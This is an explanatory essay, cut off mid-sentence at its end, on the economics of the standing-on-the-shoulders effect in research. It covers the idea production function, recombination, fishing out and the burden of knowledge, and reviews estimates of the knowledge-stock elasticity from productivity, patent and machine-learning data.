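# The "standing on the shoulders" effect in research, and the evidence from machine learning

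## What is the standing-on-the-shoulders effect?

The standing-on-the-shoulders effect is the help that existing knowledge gives to new research. It lets the same research effort yield more new ideas than it would have earlier, because researchers can use solutions that others have already found. For example, someone who learns calculus at school can use it in physics without having to invent it. Researchers also tend to find the easier ideas first, which makes the remaining ones harder to reach. Economists compare this opposing effect to fishing out a pond. How fast knowledge grows depends on the balance between the two effects and on how many people do research.

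In the twelfth century, John of Salisbury credited the philosopher Bernard of Chartres with comparing the scholars of his day to dwarfs on the shoulders of giants, who see further only because of where they sit. Isaac Newton applied the image to himself in the 1670s. In *Introduction to Economic Growth*, Jones and Vollrath take the economists' name for the effect from Newton's line and note that he had benefited from Kepler's work.

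### Why one idea can serve many researchers

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't limit another's. Most goods, by contrast, wear out or at least can serve only one user at a time. Romer compares the design for a new product with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. A design costs almost nothing to copy compared with creating it, any number of firms can use it at once, and it remains usable after the designer's death. A society can therefore accumulate designs, theorems and software without limit, while each person has only so many years to acquire skills.

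A design can also be used both to make a product and to help invent other products, and a patent restricts only the first use. If an inventor patents a widget, nobody else may make or sell widgets without permission, but other inventors may study the patent application and apply what they learn to a different product. The original inventor earns money from the first use but not the second. Economists call such an unpaid benefit a spillover.

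In Romer's model, this spillover makes research more productive over time. He compares an engineer working today with one who worked a hundred years ago with the same amount of education. Today's engineer gets more done because they can use solutions to design problems from the past century.

Nonrivalry alone does not establish that conclusion, though. It explains how every researcher can use the whole stock of knowledge at once, but not how much that stock helps with the remaining problems. Researchers can share old results just as freely in a field where everything easy has already been found.

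### The idea production function

Romer assumed a particular strength for the effect. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the assumption clashed with the record of the industrialized economies, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation is now the usual way to write down how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

A is the knowledge stock, the level of technology reached so far. In Romer's model it is a count of designs, but in empirical work it is more often an index, such as the productivity of an economy. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the amount researchers add to the stock per unit of time, or loosely "new ideas per year".

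L is research effort, measured most simply by the number of researchers. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) argues that laboratories, instruments and computers belong in the equation too, because hiring more researchers cannot easily make up for a lack of them. An economist who leaves equipment out may mistake a shortage of equipment for a shortage of ideas.

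The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage change in new ideas when research effort at a given moment rises by 1%. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. Jones and Vollrath put λ between zero and one because people who work at the same time may duplicate one another's results, which they call the stepping-on-toes effect. They compare it to traffic, where each driver slows the others by a negligible amount but the delays add up to a jam. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies new ideas by 1.68.

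The constant θ (theta) is a scale factor. It accounts for the units of measurement and for anything that affects research productivity but doesn't depend on A or L.

The shoulders effect enters through φ (phi), the exponent on the knowledge stock. This exponent is the percentage change in new ideas per year when the knowledge stock rises by 1% and effort stays fixed. Economists call such a ratio of percentage changes an elasticity.

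φ is a net figure. Imagine that the shoulders effect on its own would multiply the yield of research by A^s, and that fishing out on its own would multiply it by A^(-f). Together they give A^(s-f), so φ = s - f. Someone who has data only on research effort and the knowledge stock can estimate the difference and cannot recover the two parts. A φ of 0.2 fits a world in which s is 0.3 and f is 0.1. It fits equally well a world in which s is 2 and f is 1.8, where earlier knowledge is an enormous help and the remaining problems are enormously harder. By the same reasoning, a negative φ is no proof that earlier ideas were useless to later researchers. To learn how large the help is by itself, one needs other evidence, such as cases in which researchers gained or lost access to a particular piece of knowledge.

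### What different values of φ imply

The value of φ determines how the stock of ideas grows when research effort stays constant. When φ is negative, fishing out outweighs standing on shoulders, and the same researchers add fewer ideas each year. When φ is zero, the two effects cancel. Jones and Vollrath illustrate this case with a research workforce that produces 100 new ideas every year. The stock keeps growing, but its growth rate falls toward zero. If the stock starts at 1,000 ideas, it grows by 10% in the first year, but by only 1% a year once it reaches 10,000.

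Between zero and one, the shoulders effect outweighs fishing out, so a constant workforce adds more to the stock each year than the year before. The additions still grow by a smaller percentage than the stock does, so the growth rate also falls here, but more slowly.

When the value is exactly one, the additions grow in proportion to the stock, and a constant workforce produces exponential growth. Romer assumed this value, and he called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the proportional form partly for mathematical convenience and partly because he saw nothing in recent history to suggest that research opportunities were diminishing.

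With a φ of one, Romer's equation makes the growth rate proportional to research effort, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. But research effort in the advanced economies rose enormously over the twentieth century, while Jones and Vollrath report that average growth in the United States stayed close to 1.8% a year. Jones therefore required φ to be less than one. The evidence counts against a φ of one, and even more against a higher value, but Jones and Vollrath stress that φ may still be positive and quite large.

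Above one, each addition to the stock raises the growth rate, so progress speeds up even if effort doesn't increase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration, and describes a value of exactly one as a knife edge between acceleration and fizzling out.

The table gives one value from each range. Every row holds research effort fixed.

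| φ | New ideas per year when A doubles | Growth rate when A doubles | Long-run path of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | × 0.5 | × 0.25 | rises with the square root of time |
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.5 | rises in a straight line |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | rises with the square of time |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | exponential |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | faster than exponential |

In the last row, the equation implies that A becomes infinite at a finite date. No real technology can do that, so a φ above one can describe at most a limited period.

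### The growth-rate form and the return to research

Many papers write the same equation with the growth rate on the left. Dividing both sides by A gives

(dA/dt)/A = θ L^λ A^(-β), with β = 1 - φ

Here β (beta) is the rate at which proportional progress slows as knowledge accumulates, with effort fixed. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, says he has alternated between the two versions in his papers. The φ version makes it easy to see whether past discoveries help or hinder on balance. The β version is useful for thinking of ideas as percentage improvements. Romer's model is the case in which β is 0 and λ is 1.

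The same finding can be reported as a φ of 0.5, which suggests that research gets easier as knowledge accumulates, or as a β of 0.5, which suggests that it gets harder. A reader who meets the claim that "ideas are getting harder to find" therefore needs to know whether it is based on φ or β. If it is based on a positive β, the claim is compatible with a strong shoulders effect.

The growth-rate form also shows what happens when research effort grows steadily, as it has for most of modern history. For the knowledge stock to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, which means that the push from rising L has to offset the drag from rising A exactly. In symbols, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

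growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey ways to measure these parameters and write the ratio λ/β as r, the return to research. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, so a research workforce growing 1% a year sustains 2% annual growth in the knowledge stock. If researchers duplicate one another's work enough to lower λ to 0.5, r falls to 1. The formula requires β to be positive, meaning φ is below one, and in that case steady exponential progress needs steady growth in effort.

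### More ideas and slower growth

An example with φ = 0.5 and a team of fixed size shows the difference between more ideas and faster growth. The knowledge stock starts at 100, and the team initially adds 10 units a year, which is 10% growth.

When the stock has doubled to 200, the team adds 10 × 2^0.5, or about 14.1 units a year. Its output has risen by 41% with no new staff, because the stock of knowledge is larger. But the stock now grows by only 7.1% a year, down from 10%. At a stock of 400, the team adds 20 units a year, twice its original output, and the growth rate is down to 5%.

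The stock takes 8.3 years to double the first time, 11.7 the second and 16.6 the third, each about 1.41 times as long as the one before. Under exponential growth, the doubling times would be equal. To hold growth at 10% a year, the team would have to grow by 41% for every doubling of the stock if λ is 1, and by 100% if λ is 0.5.

Research productivity (proportional progress per unit of research effort) falls throughout this example, even though the shoulders effect is always strong enough to outweigh fishing out.

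Growiec and colleagues found a similar split in American patents between 1968 and 2019. Patent applications per researcher rose by about 1.1% a year on average, but applications per researcher divided by the stock of patents in force fell by about 1.3% a year. Patents are a rough proxy for ideas. Firms may have become more willing to file, so the rise in applications could overstate the rise in ideas, in which case the fall in the second measure would be steeper.

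A value of φ means little without an explanation of how A was measured. In the example, a "new idea" meant one unit of A. If A is an index of efficiency, that unit is not a discovery in the everyday sense. Suppose instead that each discovery raises efficiency by a constant percentage, as in quality-ladder models of growth, and that the percentage is 10%. The team in the example then makes roughly one discovery a year when the stock is at 100, and one about every 17 months when the stock is at 200. Its discoveries come more slowly, but each adds 20 units rather than 10, so the team still adds more units per year. Research has therefore become easier when measured in units of efficiency, and harder when measured in discoveries. Erdil and colleagues warn that it is often unclear whether a given series, its logarithm or its exponential is the better choice for A.

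### Terms from machine learning

Machine learning is unusually good for testing these ideas because its researchers measure progress often and in numbers. A machine learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the program on many examples and adjusting the numbers step by step to reduce the errors. Computation, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic this takes, and it requires chips, electricity and time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models from different years.

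Algorithmic efficiency commonly serves as A in the equation. It is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so if a new training method reaches last year's score with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so an index that stood at 1 in 2019 would have reached 700. Estimating φ also requires knowing how much research effort went into the improvement, which depends on whose effort is counted.

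Chess illustrates the difficulty. Erdil and colleagues trace the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Successive versions needed less computation to play at a given strength, and efficiency jumped in 2020, when the program adopted neural-network methods. Those methods came from a research field far larger than chess programming. Dividing the gain by the work of Stockfish's own developers would overstate their productivity that year, because it would leave out most of the research that made the gain possible.

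## How does earlier progress make later innovation easier or harder?

Like Stockfish's developers, inventors often build on work from other fields. They combine existing ideas, use tools that others built, and adapt technologies that many industries share. But earlier researchers have already made many of the easier discoveries, and newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute.

### Combining old ideas into new ones

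Most inventions consist largely of parts that already existed. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Drug chemists vary and recombine known structures, and programmers assemble applications from libraries of existing code, as the economist Teng points out.

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a growth model on this observation. He compares inventors to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get better ones. In the model, researchers pair two existing ideas and, with enough development work and some luck, obtain a new one. They can then pair the new idea with others. For instance, once someone had invented the light bulb, others could use it in desk lamps and headlights.

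A stock of n ideas contains n(n-1)/2 different pairs, since each idea can pair with n-1 others and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. With a large stock, ten times as many ideas give about a hundred times as many pairs.

Most of these pairs are worthless. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof once asked whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. The table follows an example in the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, which starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs work. Researchers test every untested pair in each round, and the table rounds the number of new ideas down.

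| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | about 153 million | about 1.5 million |

The stock grows by roughly half in each of the first three rounds, nearly doubles in the fourth, and grows more than ninefold in the sixth. As long as researchers can test every pair, the number of new ideas rises more than proportionally with the stock, as it does when φ is above one.

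But tests cost money. If each one costs $1 million, the entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year, which is enough for round 6 but far too few for round 7. From then on, research resources limit progress, rather than the number of possible combinations. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones.

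Past that point, the extra pairs from a larger stock of ideas no longer help by themselves. If a fixed research budget pays for a fixed number of tests, and 1% of them succeed, researchers find the same number of new ideas each year however many already exist, so φ is zero. Growth continues in Weitzman's model because new technologies raise income, which pays for more research. Recombination would keep making a fixed group of researchers more productive only if they got better at choosing which combinations to test.

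### Why intermediate steps matter

Counting pairs treats every idea as an equally useful part. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) simulated invention in a setting where some parts matter much more than others. The inventions were logic circuits, which turn binary inputs into binary outputs. A computer can check exactly what a circuit does, but Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution* that it would struggle to judge whether a combination of papermaking and the Haber process, which makes ammonia, was useful.

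Most runs began with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step, the program picked 2 to 12 existing circuits, wired them together at random and compared the result with a list of goals, such as adding two numbers of a given length. It kept a new circuit that came closer to a goal than any earlier one or did the same job with fewer resources. That circuit then became a component for later steps.

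The program found a circuit for adding two 8-bit numbers (numbers with eight binary digits) within 64,000 steps when it had a short list of goals that led toward addition. Random wiring alone would have had a negligible chance of finding one, since more than 10^177,554 functions have the same number of inputs and outputs. Progress came in bursts. Soon after the program found a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. A few circuits became components of many others, while most had few uses. Machine learning researchers also reuse some parts heavily, such as the transformer, a neural-network design first published for machine translation.

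Arthur and Polak then removed one intermediate goal, the full adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carried digit. Within a million steps, the program failed to find even a circuit for adding two 2-bit numbers. It could still have built a full adder from the parts it had, but without that goal it had no criterion for keeping circuits that came close to one. The program also did worse when they replaced the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size.

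The simulation probably overstates how much a missing step would hold engineers back, because they can plan the intermediate steps toward a distant goal instead of wiring parts together at random. It also worked best on goals that could be met by repeating a pattern. A circuit for adding long numbers, for example, mostly repeats the circuit for adding short ones. When Arthur and Polak set complicated random functions as the goals, the program often failed to reach them from the standard intermediate steps. Earlier solutions help most when later problems share their structure, which a count of existing ideas doesn't measure.

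### Tools and methods of invention

Researchers also inherit tools, which can help with a discovery without becoming part of it. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) gives the example of a developer who solves a system of linear equations with a one-line call to a numerical library. The computer still has to do the arithmetic, but the developer doesn't have to write and test the procedure.

Some tools make many later inventions easier. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the "invention of a method of inventing". It was a breeding procedure that seed producers could repeat to create a variety for each locality, rather than a single improved plant that farmers could grow anywhere.

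Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied this idea to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018). They argued that deep learning could become a method of invention for many fields at once, whereas they saw robotics mainly as a way to automate particular tasks. They found a marked shift since 2009 toward research that applies learning methods to practical problems. The shift is evidence that researchers adopted the method, but it doesn't establish that they discovered more per hour of work as a result.

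### How AI changes the search for combinations

Weitzman's limit was the capacity to process combinations, and AI tools may raise that capacity by helping researchers decide what to test. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, generating specific designs, and testing them. They multiply the stages' productivities to get that of the whole process. Doubling any one therefore doubles the total, but a very low value at one stage holds the total down even when the others are high.

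At the idea stage, a team may combine any number of existing ideas, not just two. With A ideas, it can form 2^A - 1 combinations. Just 266 ideas give about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore assume that a team can search only a small part of this space, and that the part grows in proportion to A:

J = A × ln 2

J, the effective number of combinations the team can search, equals the number of ideas times ln 2, which is about 0.69. Ten ideas give 1,023 possible combinations and a J of about 7. Twenty ideas give more than a million possible combinations, but J only doubles, to about 14. Agrawal and colleagues chose this assumption so that their model would match Romer's equation, in which φ is one. The model shows how recombination could produce that value, but it isn't evidence that recombination does.

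AI has so far helped most at the design stage. Suppose a team wants a small molecule that binds to a certain protein, and exactly one candidate among a vast number will work. If the team picks at random, its chance of success on each test is one divided by the number of candidates. A generative model, which has learned from data what successful molecules look like, can propose candidates with a higher chance of success, γ (gamma). The expected number of tests needed to find the molecule is 1/γ. If the tool raises γ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the team can expect to run 100 tests rather than 10,000, even though the number of possible molecules hasn't changed. The tool depends on earlier research, because its training data often come from past successes on related problems.

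Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named three conditions under which AI can help in this way. The space of possibilities must be too large to search exhaustively, there must be a clear measure of success, and researchers must have enough real or simulated data to train the model. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all three, and DeepMind's AlphaFold now does it well. AI has less to learn from in fields with few surprising observations, such as parts of physics.

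Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will still be needed at some stages, particularly in finding ideas, for perhaps the next ten years. As an example of what is hard for AI, they give puzzles in which people infer a rule from two or three examples. But they also report that AI scores on the second version of those puzzles rose from the low single digits in 2025 to 54.2% by January 2026, close to an average individual's 60%, so the assumption may not hold for ten years.

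In an earlier paper, *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl modelled a team whose ability to search weakens as ideas accumulate, so that progress slows but never stops. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts that they doubted AI could remove the problem in the long run, because there would eventually be too many combinations of ideas for any computer to check. This is a strong argument against checking every combination, but a weaker one against a tool that learns to skip nearly all of them. Such a tool could still miss good combinations unlike anything in its training data.

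A single improvement in search tools raises θ, the scale factor in the idea production function. Better tools raise φ only if they keep improving as the stock of knowledge grows.

### General-purpose technologies

Some technologies help inventors in many industries. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. Such a technology spreads widely and has a lot of room for improvement. Each improvement also makes innovation more productive in the industries that use the technology, which they called "innovational complementarity". When chips become smaller and cheaper, for instance, hearing aid designers can attempt products that would have been too bulky or expensive before.

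New uses enlarge the market for the technology, which gives its makers more reason to improve it, and the improvements make further uses worthwhile. But when a chip maker or a hearing-aid maker innovates, part of the profit goes to the other, because better chips improve hearing aids and better hearing aids increase demand for chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that the makers of a technology and the firms that use it may therefore both innovate too little and too late.

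The electric motor was a general-purpose technology that served mainly to drive machines, while hybrid breeding was a method of invention with a narrow range of uses. Agrawal and colleagues place AI in both categories and call it a "general purpose meta-technology", a widely useful technology for developing other technologies. They expect its benefits to depend on complementary investments, such as training scientists and reorganizing laboratories. In their model, a given improvement in AI raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists know how to use it. An economist who measures research productivity soon after such a technology arrives may therefore count these investments before most of the benefits appear.

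### Fishing out

Earlier work can help a lot without making the next step easier. Sunehag illustrates this with a program that checks whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The string grows by one digit each time. Starting from scratch, the program takes n + 1 steps for a string of n digits. If it saves its previous answer and its place in the string, it takes only 2. Over 100 strings, this cuts the total from 5,150 steps to 200. Yet the hundredth string takes as much work as the second, because the work required from scratch and the saving both grow by one step per digit. The next task becomes easier only when the saving grows faster than the work required from scratch.

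One reason innovation gets harder is fishing out, which economists often describe as researchers picking the easy ideas first. It can also occur when researchers don't know which ideas are easy. Suppose they test possible methods in random order and use only the best one found so far. After K tests, the chance that the next method beats the best is about 1/K, since each method is equally likely to be the best. That chance is about one in ten after 10 tests and one in a thousand after 1,000. Jones proves a general version of this result that holds for almost any distribution of quality.

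How much a successful test adds depends on the distribution. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution (bell curve), extremely good methods are very rare. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives figures for a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the best existing method scores 0, researchers need to test two more on average to find a better one. If it scores 1, they need to test about six, and if it scores 5, more than 3 million.

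Recombination can offset this. In Jones's model, researchers can include or leave out each ingredient in a recipe, so every new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, which is also thin-tailed, each doubling raises the quality of the best recipe by about the same amount. The best recipe's quality therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients, and steady percentage growth in quality requires steady percentage growth in ingredients. In the model, a growing population of researchers makes that possible.

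This result depends on researchers being able to sort through recipes with little effort. If each recipe took money or time to evaluate, they could evaluate more only as fast as their resources grew, and progress would slow. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never occur to an inventor, in which case sorting would take almost no effort. Nobody knows how far this holds for large modern research projects. Better search tools would help either way, because they make it easier to discard bad combinations.

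Jones tests his model against one by Samuel Kortum (1997), in which the flow of valuable new ideas stays constant while the number of researchers grows. In Jones's model, each idea is a small improvement, so steady growth requires a rising flow of ideas. The annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours Jones's model. He also cites Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents with a novel combination of technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades.

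However, *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy, 2018) found that American patents have made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. In the models Clancy considers, inventors learn from earlier successes which parts work well together, and they eventually run out of ideas unless someone makes new connections. Both findings can hold, because a patent may be the first to combine three components even though earlier inventors had already joined every pair of them.

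Computer chips are the usual example of research getting harder. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, has risen eighteenfold since the early 1970s. Agrawal and colleagues note that each chip researcher's output has still been rising if measured as an absolute amount rather than a percentage.

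Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied more than four decades of data on American firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per research dollar. If patents stand in for ideas, this is compatible with fishing out, because the flow of ideas also rises in Jones's model while each idea becomes a smaller percentage improvement. But EIG reports that Fort and colleagues also found no sign that turning ideas into firm growth was getting harder, which is more difficult to reconcile with the view that the typical idea is worth less than it used to be.

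### The burden of knowledge

Fishing out makes the remaining problems harder, and researchers also need longer to prepare to tackle them. Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the idea production function) set out this "burden of knowledge" argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Everyone is born knowing nothing, so as knowledge accumulates, new researchers must either study for longer, which can leave fewer years for research, or specialize more narrowly. A specialist can reach the frontier of a small field quickly but needs colleagues to cover the rest of a project.

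Benjamin Jones used data on American inventors to test whether innovation gets harder as the knowledge that inventors must learn accumulates. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, worked in larger teams and specialized more. As his theory predicted, teams were also larger and inventors more specialized in fields with a deeper base of knowledge. Age at first invention varied little between fields, which fits a theory in which people who enter a demanding field mainly narrow their expertise rather than study for longer.

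The burden need not grow with every discovery, because new knowledge sometimes replaces old. Medieval astronomers had to master a system of circles upon circles to predict the motion of the planets. After Copernicus put the sun at the centre and Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, students could skip most of that system, though Copernicus and Kepler had needed to know it. Tools can also reduce how much people need to learn. A programmer can write useful software without knowing how to design a chip, because that knowledge is built into the machine.

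The trends in age and specialization may have other causes. Committees that award research grants may favour established scientists, for example, or cautious projects that need a lot of labour. This could explain why academics have become older and more specialized. It explains less about inventors in industry, where firms have commercial reasons to let capable young people work on new products.

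Teams have grown in AI research too. In a sample of 5,186 AI papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, the average numbers of authors and references both rose between 1983 and 2023. They rose faster in a second sample of 1,422 prominent preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). If reference lists grew because authors had more to read, and teams grew because one person could no longer cover it all, the burden of knowledge is growing in AI as well.

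Changing habits could produce the same figures. Graduate students may now need more papers to get a job, and sharing authorship is an easy way to get them. Authors may also cite more work because reviewers expect it, or cite their friends. If the number of papers has grown faster than the number of AI researchers, papers have become easier to produce, but that doesn't show how much each one contributes.

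The samples also mix newcomers with senior researchers, who may collaborate and cite more. Restricting the comparison to first-time authors would remove that problem, and recording their ages would show whether people now take longer to reach the research frontier. Neither step would rule out a general change in citation or authorship customs.

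## How strong is the effect outside machine learning?

Economists have estimated φ for countries, industries and individual firms, and their results range from well below zero to above one. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured knowledge and what they assumed about λ. Natural experiments provide narrower evidence by measuring how much researchers gain when they can use a particular piece of earlier work.

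### Estimates from productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report the eighteenfold rise in the number of chip researchers in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They compared research effort with technological progress in several American fields, including chips, crops and medicine, and in the economy as a whole. For the whole economy, they used total factor productivity as the knowledge stock. This is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital can't account for. They measured research effort as spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired.

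Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, according to Erdil and colleagues. When both grow steadily, the return to research, r, equals the growth rate of productivity divided by that of research effort, which gives about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and got about 0.32. If λ is 1, an r of 0.32 means β is about 3.1 and φ is about -2.1.

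Taken at face value, a φ of -2.1 means that fishing out far outweighs the shoulders effect. Once productivity has doubled, a research workforce of fixed size adds less than a quarter as much to it each year as before. Productivity's percentage growth rate falls to less than an eighth of its earlier level, and the country would need 8.6 times as many researchers to restore it.

Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the analysis on three decades of firm data from China and Germany and found that research productivity had fallen there, as it had in the United States.

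The wage series is one weakness of the American figure. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able. The average graduate's wage would then rise more slowly than that of a researcher of constant ability, and dividing research spending by it would overstate the growth of research effort. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with wages that grow one percentage point a year faster. This lowers β for the whole economy to 2.5. Using output per person instead of wages gives 2.6. Either way, φ is still negative, at about -1.5.

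The table converts some of the results with faster-growing wages into values of φ. All of them assume that λ is 1.

| Measure of the knowledge stock | Period | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, whole economy | 1930–2015 | 2.5 | -1.5 |
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Productivity, semiconductor industry | 1975–2011 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Productivity, agriculture (American research) | 1970–2007 | 1.6 | -0.6 |
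| Corn yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 6.4 | -5.4 |
| Cotton yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 1.8 | -0.8 |
| Cotton yield (seed research and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | -1.7 | 2.7 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 1.0 | 0 |

Chips have a strongly positive φ even though research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the knowledge stock. For chips, research productivity fell by 5.8% a year while the number of transistors grew by about 35%, so β is about 0.2. For corn, research productivity fell by 8.9% a year while yields grew by only about 1.4%, so β is 6.4. Most of the difference between the two β values comes from how fast the chosen index grows.

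The two rows for cotton differ only in which research they count. Counting only research on seeds gives a φ of -0.8, which means that fishing out outweighs the shoulders effect. Adding research on crop protection, such as pest control, raises φ to 2.7. This second figure probably shows that a few decades of data on one crop are too little to estimate φ precisely, not that cotton research can accelerate without limit.

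### Estimates from patents

Studies based on patents usually give higher values. They measure new ideas by the patents a country or firm obtains each year, and the knowledge stock by the patents it has accumulated. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) surveys existing estimates, in which the patent-based values of φ range from near 0 to above 1. The paper uses φ = 0.5 to illustrate its own growth model.

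Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira pooled independent estimates of φ in a meta-analysis, *Spillovers in the Production of Knowledge* (2018). Erdil and colleagues summarize the result as weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, meaning φ is positive but somewhat below 1. In *Stepping on Toes in the Production of Knowledge* (2020), Sequeira and Neves pooled estimates of λ and found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, so λ is probably below the commonly assumed value of 1.

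A meta-analysis reduces the influence of chance errors in individual studies, but it can't remove an error that most of them share. National institutions are a likely source of such an error. Countries with good universities and reliable courts tend to have many old patents and many new ones. Unless a study separates the effect of those institutions from the effect of the old patents, its estimate of φ will be too high.

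Patent studies also differ in whose knowledge they count. In *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (2000), Michael Porter and Scott Stern compared industrialized countries and found that new patents rose roughly in proportion to a country's own stock of patents, which by itself would suggest a φ near one. But for a given domestic stock and research effort, countries produced fewer new patents when the stock in the rest of the world was larger. Porter and Stern called this "raising the bar", since an invention has to be new to the world to earn a patent. A φ near one for a single country is therefore compatible with a much lower φ for the world, because one country's new patents may partly come at the expense of other countries' patents.

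Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, estimated a knowledge production function for American firms and found that they produce more new knowledge when the knowledge stock is larger. The highest research productivity among firms also rose over time. Klüppel and Knott concluded that the fishing out of ideas doesn't appear to explain the decline in research productivity, and offered preliminary evidence for other causes.

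However, Klüppel and Knott also report that research productivity kept falling from year to year, even after accounting for each firm's knowledge and research labour. This decline appears in their "year effects", which capture whatever affects all firms at once. If all firms draw on the same supply of ideas, a shrinking supply would show up there too. So their results are good evidence that knowledge helps the firms that have it, but weaker evidence that the common supply of ideas isn't shrinking.

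Teresa Fort and colleagues also used patent counts, and found that firms haven't been getting fewer ideas per research dollar. In an April 2025 version of their paper, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was 50% higher than in 1977, according to the magazine Asterisk. The ratio varies so much that Fort and colleagues couldn't be confident it had risen, but they could rule out a fall as large as the one Bloom and colleagues found.

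Firms can file more patents by patenting smaller inventions. Fort and colleagues checked for this by counting breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977, but the stock-market value of the average patent fell. Asterisk attributes the fall to good inventions having more trouble winning market share. EIG's account of the same work suggests the opposite, so this part of the argument is less settled than the patent counts.

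If Asterisk's explanation is right, estimates based on productivity will underestimate φ. Suppose plant breeders keep developing better seeds, but farmers are slow to buy them because they haven't heard of the new varieties or think they are risky. Average yields will stall, and an economist who uses yields to measure the stock of knowledge will conclude that breeders have run out of ideas.

### Why the data cannot separate β from λ

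Even with perfect measures of knowledge and effort, the American data would leave φ uncertain, because research effort and productivity have both grown fairly steadily since the 1940s. When growth at a given pace takes more and more researchers, the remaining ideas may be harder to find (a high β), or the additional researchers may duplicate one another's work (a low λ). To tell these apart, an economist needs periods in which effort grew quickly and knowledge didn't, or the reverse.

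Such periods are rare. Erdil and colleagues calculate that research effort and productivity in the data of Bloom and colleagues have a correlation of 0.974, where 1 would mean that they move in perfect step. They give a rule of thumb for the damage: multiply the number of observations by 1 - ρ², where ρ (rho) is the correlation. With 67 yearly observations,

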